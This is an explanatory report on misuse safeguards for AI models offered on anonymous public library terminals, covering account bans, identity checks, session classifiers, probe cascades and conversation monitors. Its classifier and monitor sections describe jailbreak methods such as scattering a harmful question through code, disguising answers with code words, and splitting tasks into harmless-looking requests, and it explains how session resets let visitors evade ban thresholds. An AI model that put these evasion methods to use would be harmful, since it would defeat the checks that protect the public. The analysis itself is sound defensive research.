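# Misuse safeguards for capable AI models on anonymous shared terminals

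## Public terminals and the models people reach through them

A shared terminal is a public computer that software wipes or resets between users. Libraries have run them since the early years of the web, and schools and cafés run them too. In 2025 and 2026, some libraries began to offer capable AI models on them, including chatbots, coding tools and image generators. Visitors can sometimes use these terminals without proving who they are.

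Misuse safeguards are the measures that keep people from using a model to do harm. The companies behind the large models base much of this work on user accounts. They track warning signs on each account over time, restrict or ban the account when the signs add up, and offer some riskier features only to users whose identity they have checked. These measures depend on each account being used by one person, which is often not the case at a shared terminal, so other safeguards are needed there.

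The *venue* is the library, school or café that owns the terminal. The *provider* is the company or body that runs the model and receives the requests. Sometimes an *intermediary* between them supplies the interface or the subscriptions. For example, Pueblo's library district in Colorado announced a partnership with BoodleBox, an AI learning and collaboration platform (Smith, *Pueblo Library District partners with AI platform, BoodleBox*, 2026). A *session* is one person's continuous use of a terminal, from start to reset. An *exchange* is one request to a model and the model's answer.

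Libraries give practical reasons for offering public access to AI. In Route Fifty's *How libraries can help the public engage with AI* (2026), Mila Gasco Hernandez, who studies government technology at the University at Albany, says libraries help people move from knowing about AI to putting it to use. San Jose opened an AI learning center in its main library in 2026 with that aim. In *A.I. should be free at public libraries*, Gaudet (2026) argues that free public access is reasonable compensation because AI companies profit from the work of millions of writers who never consented.

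### Four arrangements

The simplest arrangement is a chatbot that answers without a login. Axiell, a library software supplier, runs a catalogue assistant like this, with no accounts or visitor profiles. It still stores conversations under a pseudonym for a short period before deleting them, and uses the pooled records to compile statistics on topics, languages and peak hours.

In a handed-over session, staff log in to a service with the library's or an intermediary's subscription, then pass the open session to the visitor, who doesn't need the password. The provider sees one paying customer, but dozens of strangers may use the account in a week.

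A visitor can also sign in to a personal account on the public machine. Account-level enforcement, which involves collecting warning signs on one account and then restricting or banning it, works roughly as it does at home, because the account follows the person from machine to machine. It is weaker if the visitor has just opened the account, because a new account has little history to show warning signs.

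Finally, the venue can run an open-weight model itself. The developer of such a model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. In *AI for Academic Libraries*, Downes (2026) relays librarian Kari Weaver's recommendations of Ministral-3 14B, Qwen3 14B and Olmo-3 as models that can handle many ordinary library tasks, with LM Studio or Ollama to run them. (14B means 14 billion parameters, which fits on a good workstation and is far smaller than the strongest hosted models.) The attraction is privacy, since no request leaves the building. *Open-Weight AI Models for Local and Private Use* (2026), from OCUL, a consortium of Ontario university libraries, also presents local models as a good fit with the American Library Association's code of ethics.

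According to the Standard-Examiner's *Weber County Library System rolls out BrAIny AI program at all branches* (2026), the library system in Weber County, Utah, runs open models on its own hardware at five branches, with content guardrails and no internet connection. BrAIny has user accounts, so a local model need not be anonymous, although staff say they cannot look into the accounts.

What each party can see follows mostly from how the web works, and varies with the contract and the settings:

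| Arrangement | Provider | Intermediary | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without login | Text of the session; the venue's network address; a browser cookie until the reset | Usually absent; if it runs the chatbot, the text | Which terminal, when, and which site |
| Handed-over session | Text of the session, under an account that many visitors share | Which session went where and when; possibly browsing activity | The visitor who asked, and the time; possibly old chats left in the account |
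| Visitor's own account | Text of the session, tied to the account's history elsewhere | Usually absent | Which terminal, when, and which site |
| Local open-weight model | No outside provider; the model's developer receives nothing | Nothing, unless the venue grants a supplier access | Whatever the venue chooses to log, up to the full text |

The provider of a hosted model can read a request but cannot see who is at the terminal. The librarian can, but normally does not see the request, because web traffic is encrypted and staff do not read over shoulders. Neither has both pieces of information, as a bank or an employer would when investigating misuse. With a local model, both are available within the library, though a public library is unlikely to employ anyone who can judge whether a chemistry question is dangerous.

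### The Public AI Libraries pilot

The Public AI Libraries Project is the clearest working example of handed-over sessions. Public AI describes it as a nonprofit run by a small team of technologists and librarians, with two sister projects, the Public AI Network and the Public AI Inference Utility. Libraries join as pilot partners. The project compares its service to a library's database subscriptions, which give people shared access so that they don't each have to pay. Training slides for Delaware library staff, *AI Update for Reference Services August 2026* (2026), list it as a cloud-based workstation, "aka the 'kiosk'".

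Besides its own chat assistant, Public AI lists Replit for writing and deploying code, Midjourney for images, Suno for music, Runway for video, Gamma for presentations and Edison for scientific work. This breadth matters for safeguards because a request for help with a sick houseplant and a request to deploy a working program go to different companies. Each company has its own filters and its own definition of abuse, and none of them sees the whole visit.

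Visitors get logged-in sessions through PublicPass, a pair of browser extensions from Public AI. The visitor's browser runs PublicPass User, and staff run Public AI Pass Admin, which Public AI describes as a console for sending and managing authenticated sessions. The visitor requests a session, a staff member sends one from a machine that is already logged in, and the visitor accepts it. The service then opens as if the visitor had signed in.

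Websites usually recognise a logged-in browser by a token, often a cookie, that they issue at login. Passing on a session presumably means sending that token to a second browser. The service then treats both browsers as the same customer, and the token can keep working after the visitor's turn ends unless something removes or cancels it. Such a scheme therefore needs a time limit and an automatic logout more than an ordinary terminal does, to stop one visitor from continuing indefinitely and the next from using a session left open. These controls don't help the provider identify which visitor sent which request.

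The project declares in the Chrome Web Store that its visitor extension handles web history, user activity and website content, and that its staff extension also handles authentication information. These broad store categories describe what the software may access while it does its job, and a developer can handle all of this data without keeping any. An intermediary's statement that it stores no conversations covers only its own systems, so a prompt typed into Midjourney still goes to Midjourney. Provo City Library warns visitors that it cannot guarantee the privacy practices of third parties and that they should keep sensitive personal information out of AI tools.

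Public AI also runs a general chat service with user accounts, separate from the library workstations. In a draft FAQ, Public AI says that chats are private by default but that it computes pooled statistics on their number, length and common topics. Users who want to leave less data behind can choose temporary chats. An intermediary could use such statistics to see that questions about malware, for example, had doubled in a month, but not to identify the sessions they came from.

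### Why libraries wipe sessions and defend anonymity

Public terminals began wiping session data to protect their users. When Google introduced managed public sessions for its Chromebook laptops, Nagarajan (2013), a product manager at the company, explained that the machine clears session data at logout for security, so that the next user starts fresh. Without the wipe, a visitor who forgot to log out of a bank or email account would leave it open to the next user. Multnomah County Library in Oregon, an early customer, had about 160 Chromebooks in 19 neighborhood libraries.

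Chromium's *Kiosk mode and public sessions (Chrome OS)* explains that a public session has no real Google account behind it and leaves no data on the device when it ends. The administrator can still install extensions in advance, set policies and add certificates. Google's *Managed guest session devices* includes a setting that ends the session after a chosen number of idle minutes, for people who walk away without logging out.

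A wipe clears only the terminal. The provider's logs remain, as does any chat history in a shared account, unless someone deletes that history or has switched it off. In a handed-over session, this history could expose one visitor's questions to another. The wipe removes most of the *linkage* on the machine, meaning evidence that two sessions belong to the same person, so a returning visitor looks new.

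The sign-in desk can work the same way. ByWater Solutions' *Libki Kiosk Management* explains that staff using Libki, a program that manages library terminals, can create guest passes in batches and print them before opening, so that visitors can use a terminal without a patron account. The session is then linked to a printed slip. These passes help travellers and people who could not get a card because they have no fixed address.

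Libraries keep terminal use anonymous because people look up illnesses, debts, divorces and their immigration status there, and some would stop if they thought a record with their name on it existed. The law often supports this privacy. Weber County Library System's *Privacy Notice*, for example, cites a Utah statute that protects reading, borrowing and research activity from unauthorized disclosure. It is much less clear whether such statutes cover conversations with a chatbot run by an outside company. *New Report From EveryLibrary Institute* (2026) introduces the institute's survey of the law on that question in all fifty states and the District of Columbia. In Washington State, Timberland Regional Library's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Guidelines* (2026) also tell the library's own staff to prefer anonymous access to AI tools wherever they can get meaningful use without registering.

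A safeguard that quietly rebuilt a profile of each visitor would undo the anonymity that libraries deliberately provide. A library might accept that to stop a catastrophe, but it would be hard to justify for catching students who cheat on homework.

### What misuse means here

The harms vary widely in size and in how much work they take. Fraud includes scam letters, fake invoices and scripts for deceiving people over the phone. Harassment includes threats and degrading images of real people, which an image generator could produce. A coding service could help with a cyberattack by finding a weakness in someone's system or writing the program that exploits it. The largest harms, which also take the most work, involve biological, chemical or other weapons, where a chatbot or a science agent might supply a step that a person could not work out alone.

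Short sessions and the trip to the library hinder a scammer, who needs volume and has to keep coming back. They may do little to hinder someone who wants one missing step towards a weapon, because that person might need only a few good answers.

Anyone who fears a ban or a police inquiry has a reason to use an anonymous terminal instead of their own account, so these terminals may attract the worst users. But a library's opening hours, staff and, often, cameras may discourage them, and a determined person has other options, such as a stolen account or an open-weight model on a private computer. No one appears to have published data showing which effect is stronger.

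### Recall, false alarms and an example library

Any misuse detector will miss some misuse and flag some harmless use. Its *recall* is the share of real misuse it catches, so a detector with 90 per cent recall misses one case in ten. Its *false positive rate* is the share of harmless use it flags. The number of mistakes of each kind also depends on the *base rate*, which is the share of all sessions that involve misuse.

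As an example, an invented library has 50 terminals that handle 1,000 sessions and 10,000 exchanges on an average day. If it is open ten hours a day, that comes to about half an hour and ten exchanges per visitor. This volume is high but plausible, since the Standard-Examiner reports 161,000 one-hour sessions in a year on Weber County's public computers, or about 440 a day. The example also assumes, without evidence, that one session in 100,000 seeks serious harm. At that rate, the library would have one such session every hundred days, or three or four a year.

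Suppose the library's detector has 90 per cent recall and a false positive rate of 1 per cent per session, which sounds respectable. It will flag about ten harmless sessions every day. Over a hundred days that makes roughly 1,000 false alarms and, with luck, one real case. Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate, and the share of flags that are real is

*rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

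With these numbers, about one flag in 1,100 is real. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1 per cent improves this to about one in 110. For half of the flags to be real, the detector must flag no more than about nine in every million harmless sessions. Flags are more reliable when the misuse is more common. If one session in 1,000 were an attempted scam, about one in twelve of the original detector's flags would be real, assuming the same recall for scams.

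If a detector classifies each exchange separately and its errors are independent, a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent per exchange becomes almost 1 per cent per session of ten exchanges.

The library also could not find out from its own records how good the detector is. Estimating a recall of 90 per cent to within ten percentage points either way requires about 35 known cases, which would take this library nearly ten years to collect. Someone would also have to use other means to find the cases the detector missed. Recall figures for rare harms nearly always come from staged tests in which people or other models play the attacker.

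### Three grades of evidence

The most relevant evidence on any safeguard would be a measurement at public AI terminals of how often visitors attempt misuse, how much of it the safeguard stops, and how many innocent people it bothers. As of December 2026, no such measurement has turned up. The Weber County figure counts sessions on ordinary public computers, not misuse. *A Comparative Analysis of Public Library Generative AI Policies* (Evjy, 2026) compares the written rules of 16 library systems but doesn't count incidents.

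Companies and researchers have tested classifiers, monitors and usage limits on commercial chatbots and in laboratories, sometimes at great scale. The results are good evidence of what a detector can recognise in text. They apply less well to anonymous shared terminals when the detector relied on an account's history, or when the test contained far more attacks than would occur at a library.

The weakest grade of evidence is experience from older public-internet practice, such as time limits, web filters, guest passes and staff supervision. Libraries have decades of this experience, and it comes from the same kinds of places and visitors. But web filters and time limits were developed for pages that already existed, while a model writes a new answer to each request.

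## What account bans and identity checks do, and why they fail here

Providers usually act against an account only after they see a pattern of suspicious requests. A single question about toxins could come from a nursing student or a crime novelist, and banning everyone who asked one would shut out many harmless users. To detect a pattern, providers use a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories such as harmless and dangerous. When the classifier flags a request, the provider records the flag on the account. If more flags accumulate, the provider uses a written rule or a human reviewer to decide whether to warn the user, restrict the account or ban it.

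### From a flag to a ban

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles threats of violence. After an automated system flags an exchange, trained reviewers read it with the surrounding conversation and look for patterns in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer review or ban the user. OpenAI may also ban the same person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal.

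OpenAI has more options short of a ban for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September. An account that reaches a risk threshold may get a deeper automated review and sometimes a manual one. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, suggest that the user apply for verified access, or suspend the account. It can also switch the model to a stricter setting for accounts that look risky, in which the model refuses most dual-use cybersecurity questions (those useful to both defenders and attackers).

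Businesses that build products on a model send their requests through an API, a connection between programs, and the provider may count flags against the customer as a whole. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an organisation that repeatedly reaches high risk thresholds gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, describes a similar approach in *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, where warnings to API customers depend on violations across their entire account.

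OpenAI relies on bans even for its gravest risks, such as biological and chemical weapons, where it writes that "we rely on refusals, blocks, and bans" to slow down attackers in its general products. Refusals and blocks act on a single exchange, while bans act on the account. The company worries less about one dangerous answer slipping through because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI estimated that this would take weeks or months. If a harmful answer got past the model's training and the filters, OpenAI expected to find the user and step in before severe harm followed. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, gives the same reason for OpenAI's focus on prolonged misuse.

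Even a mediocre detector becomes much more useful when the provider can add up its results for one person. Suppose a detector catches only half of harmful sessions and flags 1 per cent of harmless ones, and the provider bans any account with five or more flags in ten sessions. If the errors are independent, this rule bans about 62 per cent of people who seek harm in every session, but only about one harmless user in 40 million. In practice it would ban a much larger share of harmless users, because false alarms cluster on certain people. A toxicologist, for example, may set off the same classifier every day.

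### Identity tiers

An identity tier gives a verified person or organisation access to features that other users don't get. OpenAI runs one for cybersecurity, where individuals can verify their identity and organisations can apply for their teams. It runs another for biology and, in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, asks organisations to describe themselves and their planned uses.

The tiers can greatly change how much help a model gives. In one test, OpenAI asked GPT-6 Astra to write proof-of-concept exploits, which are programs that show that an attacker could use a software flaw. The model completed 2.4 per cent of these tasks with standard access and 92 per cent in a verified tier called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI still monitors users in that tier and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help.

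Anthropic asks some users for a physical government photo ID, and sometimes a live selfie, before they can use certain capabilities or as part of its checks on accounts. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists library cards among the documents it does not accept, so a library can't verify its visitors for Anthropic by checking their cards at the desk. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that some users feared for their data after Anthropic announced the checks. Library visitors who value anonymity may feel the same.

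Identity checks also make bans harder to evade. Without them, a banned person may need only a new email address to open another account. A second passport is much more difficult to get.

A visitor at a shared terminal who has no account can't enter an access tier, so a student learning to defend networks gets the same restricted model as everyone else. This makes the service less useful but no less safe. But if a library verified its own account for a higher tier and staff passed that session to visitors, each visitor would have the extra capabilities without any check. A library that hands over sessions should therefore use accounts with standard access only.

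### One person split, many people merged

At a shared terminal, the match between accounts and people can fail in two ways.

The *splitting error* occurs when one person's activity is split across separate records. At a terminal without logins, someone who asks for help with a weapon on Monday, Wednesday and Friday looks like three visitors with one suspicious session each. The flags are never counted together, so a rule that takes effect at the fifth flag is never triggered. A reviewer who opens one of the sessions cannot compare it with the person's earlier behaviour.

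The *merging error* occurs when one record combines many people's activity. In a handed-over session, the provider sees what looks like one customer asking about tax forms, a school project, a divorce and a computer virus in one afternoon. If the provider bans the account, it shuts out every visitor who depends on it. A flag on the account also doesn't identify the person who typed the request, because the account holder is the library or an intermediary and that person has left.

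Even in ordinary organisations, safeguards can wrongly treat many people as one user. Anthropic tells users that an organisation they belong to can be on hold because of unusual activity while their own account is in good standing. They can ask for a review, but a library visitor with half an hour at a terminal is unlikely to get an answer in time.

Metagov's *Terms and Privacy* (2025), which covers Public AI's general chat service, makes account holders responsible for everything done under their account, including by other people. A library that signed similar terms would be responsible for what strangers do under its account.

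Merged records quickly become useless in the example library, which gets about ten false flags a day. If all visitors shared one account and the provider banned it at the fifth flag, the account would last about half a day. If each of the 50 terminals had its own account, each account would get a false flag every five days and reach the fifth after about 25 days. The library would lose about 200 accounts in a hundred days, and in that time it would expect one session in which a visitor sought serious harm. The provider could set a higher threshold for libraries, but then a few flags from a dangerous visitor would be hard to tell from the false ones.

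OpenAI offers API customers a partial remedy called the safety identifier, a fixed code for each end user. The customer's software sends the code with every request, so OpenAI can block one person without cutting off the whole organisation. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends making the code by hashing a username or email address, which scrambles it in a way that is hard to reverse. If a user hasn't logged in, the customer can send a session ID instead.

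If a library gave each session its own ID, a ban on one visitor would not affect the others. But the blocked visitor would get a new ID in the next session, so one person would be treated as several. Using the terminal's number as the ID would keep a history, but it would mix together everyone who used that terminal. A block would also be hard to undo, because OpenAI currently cannot unblock an individual identifier. A hashed library card number would reliably identify one person, but it would create the lasting record that anonymous access is supposed to avoid.

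OpenAI is also testing a system in which an automated safety signal can lead to enforcement without its staff seeing the customer's text. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention*, customers investigate the alerts using information from their own systems. This suits a company that can identify its employees, but a library that has just wiped the session may have no records to check.

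### What a ban costs an attacker

Suppose someone makes 1,000 attempts to get harmful help from a model. The detector flags half of them, and the provider bans an account at its fifth flag. The person gets 500 flags and loses 100 accounts, each after ten attempts on average. In general, someone who makes *N* attempts loses about *Nr*/*k* accounts if the detector has a recall of *r* and the provider bans an account at its *k*th flag.

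At a terminal that keeps no memory between sessions, a rule that bans users after five flags may never trigger. The count restarts with each session, so a visitor who makes only four attempts per session never reaches five. A provider could end the session at the fifth flag, but a visitor who reached it would lose only the rest of that session.

In both cases the detector misses 500 attempts. Bans force the attacker to open a new account for every ten attempts, but they don't improve the detector's recall. At five minutes each, opening 100 accounts takes about eight hours. If each account requires a different person's passport, most people will have to give up long before the hundredth.

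### From effort to risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could turn this kind of effort into an estimate of risk. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The paper's example involves an imaginary developer and mainly considers misuse by novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. Two of the developer's six safeguards depend on accounts: identity checks, and bans with reports to the police. The others are training the model to refuse, classifiers on requests and answers, rewards for people who report jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards), and quick fixes for known jailbreaks.

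The developer hires a red team to attack the system by trying to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and records how long this takes. The developer doesn't ban anyone during this main evaluation, because constant bans would interrupt the search for jailbreaks and make the results erratic. Instead, it tells the attackers when they would have lost an account and adds time to their score. A separate red team works out how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks after a ban. Experts then adjust the figure for illegal methods that the testers can't use.

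The result is a curve, *E*(*r*), which gives the total extra time needed to get *r* harmful requests past the safeguards. Write *p*₀(*t*) for the chance that someone succeeds after working for time *t* without the AI assistant, *p*₁(*t*) for the chance with an assistant that has no safeguards, and *p*₂(*t*) for the chance with the safeguarded one. If a person can use *Q* answers a day, then

*p*₂(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*₁(*r*/*Q*).

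In other words, a person with the safeguarded assistant reaches the same chance of success, but *E*(*r*) later. Some people will have given up by then. To count them, the model uses *f*(*t*), the distribution of the time that people are willing to spend. With *a* expected attempts a year and an average damage *D* from each success, the yearly risk in each case is

*R*ᵢ = *aD* ∫ *p*ᵢ(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

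and the risk that the safeguarded assistant adds is *R*₂ − *R*₀. (In the paper's formula for *R*₀, *p*₁ appears in place of *p*₀, evidently a misprint.) Here an "attempt" means a whole project of more than two weeks, not a single request as in the ban calculation.

Moving the same assistant to a terminal without accounts changes some of these inputs:

| Input | Meaning | At a terminal without accounts |
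|---|---|---|
| *a* | Expected projects a year | Higher if anonymity attracts attackers; lower if staff and cameras deter them |
| *D* | Average damage from a success | Same |
| *f*(*t*) | How long people are willing to work | Perhaps longer, if fear of being identified had made some stop |
| *p*₀, *p*₁ | Chance of success without an assistant, or with an unprotected one | Same, if the terminal offers the same model and tools |
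| *Q* | Answers a person can use per day | Lower if sessions are short or hard to get |
| *E*(*r*) | Extra time to get past the safeguards | No time for bans and new accounts; perhaps less time for each jailbreak |

The last entry matters most. In the main evaluation, red teamers lose time for each ban they would have received, which gives them a reason to work carefully, but a visitor whose record disappears at the reset can try crude methods one after another.

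We can roughly estimate the effect with the numbers from the ban calculation. Suppose a project needs all 500 answers that the detector missed, and the person makes five attempts a day. With no safeguards, the work takes 100 days. The 500 flagged attempts add 100 days, and getting the 100 replacement accounts adds another 100 if each takes a day. The project therefore takes 300 days with bans and 200 without. If half of the people still working give up every 100 days, one in eight lasts 300 days and one in four lasts 200. Under these invented assumptions, losing the bans doubles *R*₂.

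Visiting the library takes time too. At one session a day and four attempts per session, the 1,000 attempts would take 250 days, and about 18 per cent of people would keep going that long. This delay would make up for part of the loss, but only while attackers kept to one short session a day.

Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It assumes that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long a project takes, so it leaves out the fear of arrest, which an anonymous terminal may also weaken. They add that such a safety case is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests. Even on an ordinary account, a ban at the fifth flag has the same weakness, because someone who needs three answers may get them before the provider acts.

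### How well bans work on ordinary accounts

How much a shared terminal loses by not having effective account bans also depends on how well bans work elsewhere. During the red teaming of ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run programs, OpenAI ran two days of the testers' traffic through its normal enforcement system. The system queued every tester active on those days for human review, and staff banned their accounts. This is encouraging, but people hired to attack a system send many more suspicious requests than someone who asks one careful question a week. OpenAI did not report what share of harmless users the same process would flag or ban.

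Providers ban accounts on a large scale. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) lists 690,000 banned accounts for the first half of 2025. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that it had banned 1.45 million in the second half, and its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million for January to June 2026. In that latest period, users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, about one for every nine appeals. Little can be inferred from these figures about the share of misuse Anthropic catches or the true rate of mistaken bans, because they leave out the misuse it missed and many people may not bother to appeal. The figures also count accounts rather than people, and include bans for reasons such as signing up from an unsupported country.

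One person or company can control many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of about 670 per account, as training material for their own models. One network that resold access ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced each one that Anthropic banned. Replacing a banned account costs an operation of this size little, but few lone attackers could afford anything similar.

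Individuals can also return after a ban. Newsday reported that OpenAI closed an account in June 2025 after an automated flag and a human review. The account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. According to WTOP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026), the company discovered the owner's second account only after police released the person's name.

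There is less evidence on identity checks. Anthropic lists the documents it accepts but does not report how many banned users the checks keep out. OpenAI includes stolen verified accounts among the threats it plans for. Checks that rely on an institution can also be weak. Anthropic found that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, and it has since tightened verification for all three. Special access for libraries could attract the same abuse.

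Bans on ordinary accounts seem to deter or delay individuals more than well-funded groups, although no published figure shows by how much. Ordinary accounts also leave evidence that investigators can use later. Anthropic traced fraudulent accounts through network addresses, technical details of the requests and, in one campaign, shared payment methods. A library terminal leaves less of this evidence about each visitor, because everyone shares the building's network address, the library or an intermediary pays for any subscription, and a reset clears the browser after each visit.

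## Classifiers that judge a single session

When a terminal has no accounts, the provider can still read the text of each session. A *session classifier* is a model that scores this text for signs of misuse. It works without identifying the visitor, and it can stop a harmful answer before anyone reads it, whereas a ban only affects what the person does next. But its only evidence is that session, which may contain just ten exchanges.

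### Requests, answers and exchanges

A *request classifier* checks what the visitor has typed before the model replies, and if it detects a harmful request, the model writes nothing. An *answer classifier* checks the reply as the model produces it and can cut it off partway, which helps when a harmless-looking request leads to a harmful answer.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers of 2025 used one classifier for the model's inputs and another for its outputs. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a list of written rules about what the model may help with. Under these rules, the model should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the chemicals that international law restricts most tightly. According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 per cent to 4.4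 per cent.

Neither classifier in this design has access to the whole exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that exploit this weakness. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful question through harmless material, such as computer code, and has the model put them together. In an obfuscation attack, the attacker has the model disguise its answer, for example by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that a classifier without access to the request may mistake the answer for a recipe.

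Such tricks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2 per cent of a set of very hard science questions correctly, but only 32.3 and 49 per cent under two attacks of this type. The researchers were worried by the size of the gap between the two attacks, because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's accuracy less.

An *exchange classifier* first checks the request alone. As the model writes its answer, the classifier reads it together with the request and stops it if the score gets too high. Code words such as "food flavorings" are easier to recognise next to the request that set them up. Anthropic built its version from Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, and it cost about 50 per cent more to run than the older pair of classifiers.

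### Cascades

Almost all exchanges are harmless, so running a strong classifier on every one wastes most of the computing. A *cascade* runs a lightweight classifier on every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. Only the second classifier can block an exchange, so the first can flag many harmless ones without disrupting users.

In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the cheap classifier cost about a third as much as the costlier one and passed on roughly 10 per cent of traffic. If the costlier classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is

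1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.43 units,

and the cheap stage accounts for about 77 per cent of it. To save much more, the researchers had to make the first stage cheaper still.

Their final system replaces it with a *linear probe*, which uses numbers that the guarded model computes anyway while it writes. These numbers are called activations. For each token (a word or part of a word), the probe multiplies the activations by weights learned in training and adds them up:

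*z* = *w* · *a* + *b*,

where *a* stands for the activations, *w* for the weights and *b* for a constant. A high *z* suggests harm. One odd word can produce a high score by accident, so the probe averages over recent tokens.

Each example used to train the probe had one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful answer often has a harmless opening. The researchers therefore gave most weight in training to the tokens the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so that it wouldn't learn to flag ordinary openings.

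When the averaged score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines the scores:

*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier).

The combination works better than either part because the two tend to make different mistakes. On real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of exchanges. The whole system used about one-fortieth as much computing as the exchange classifier, and Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1 per cent to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

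Only someone with access to the model's internals can run a probe. The provider of a hosted model has that access, and so does a library that runs an open-weight model, but the library would also need the skills and examples to train a probe. An intermediary that only passes text to a hosted service can use ordinary classifiers but not probes.

### Tests by paid attackers

Cunningham and colleagues gave human testers eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and asked them to find a *universal jailbreak*, one method that gets detailed answers to all of them. An automated grader compared each answer with what an unguarded model would write, and accepted answers that earned at least half the score. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

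| System | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost (older system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older: separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.01871 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 | 0.038% | 150 |
| First cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.00878 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.00505 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

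Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. The one serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a universal jailbreak.

The final system's low rate is based on one vulnerability in 198,000 queries. At the older system's rate, that many queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of one or none. The comparison is also rough because the researchers changed some of the questions, the rewards and the protected model between rounds. The three newer designs together had eight vulnerabilities in about 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the older one. The evidence that reading both sides of an exchange helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that the final system beats the other two newer designs.

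The size of the fall in refusals also depends on which system is used as the baseline. The original 2025 system refused 0.38 per cent of real traffic, and the final one flagged 0.05 per cent in a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5. But when the researchers rebuilt the older design for this study, it refused only 0.073 per cent, so most of the improvement came before they changed the design. The final system refuses slightly more than the exchange classifier did.

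Cunningham and colleagues don't mention banning any testers. They gave testers dedicated access, offered rewards of up to $35,000, and counted only the queries of people who had more than 5 per cent of their requests refused. These details suggest that testers could keep going after many refusals, as a visitor to an anonymous terminal can. In this respect, the results apply to libraries better than those of most tests by providers.

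The testers also worked faster, sending about 114 queries an hour, while a visitor to the example library sends about 20. Thirty hours of work would fill 60 half-hour sessions there, and more at the visitor's slower pace. This would deter many people from finding a jailbreak on their own, but anyone who already has a working one can use it in a single session.

The count of high-risk vulnerabilities also excludes attacks that get full answers to only one question, or even five, though that might be enough for a person who needs one missing step. Because the rules and questions cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, the results don't show how well the system would stop scams, harassment or cyberattacks.

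Skilled attackers can do better than the reward programme's results suggest. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the first cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on accounts exempt from bans. It found that automated attacks can be hard to stop in single interactions but trigger many flags, and it recommends monitoring across interactions.

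### Monitors that follow the conversation

*Decomposition* means splitting a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. Someone preparing a phishing campaign might ask for a polite reminder email, then a copy of a company's style, then a login page. A *stateful monitor* checks for misuse using the earlier requests as well as the current one. At an anonymous terminal, it can follow the conversation until the session resets.

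Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed an early monitor of this kind in 2025. After each request, a small model reads the conversation so far, estimates the chance that the user has a harmful goal, and halts the conversation if the estimate is too high. They reported that it defended successfully in 93 per cent of cases on their own collection of tasks split into smaller requests.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) extended those tasks into full conversations with AI agents, models that can act through software tools. Each monitor could flag up to 10 per cent of harmless conversations. A monitor that read only the current message caught 78 per cent of the harmful conversations, and one that used the same underlying model but read everything caught 96 per cent.

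The timing of the flags was much worse. The researchers marked a window in each harmful conversation, from the agent's first harmful step to the completion of the goal. The monitor that read everything placed its first flag inside this window in only 17 per cent of cases, and the best design did so in 50 per cent. Most of the other flags came too early, often during preparation that did no direct harm. An early flag still stops the attack, but a provider would struggle to justify one to a harmless visitor whose conversation began the same way.

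Monitors also flagged conversations in which the model had refused to help. Pramod and colleagues copied harmful conversations and changed the copies so that the agent refused at the first harmful step. With most of the underlying models they tried, even monitors designed to judge the agent's actions flagged 28 to 48 per cent of these copies. At a library, a provider might end the session of someone who had made a harmful request and received no help. A language model generated the conversations, and the benchmark doesn't test deliberate attempts to fool the monitor.

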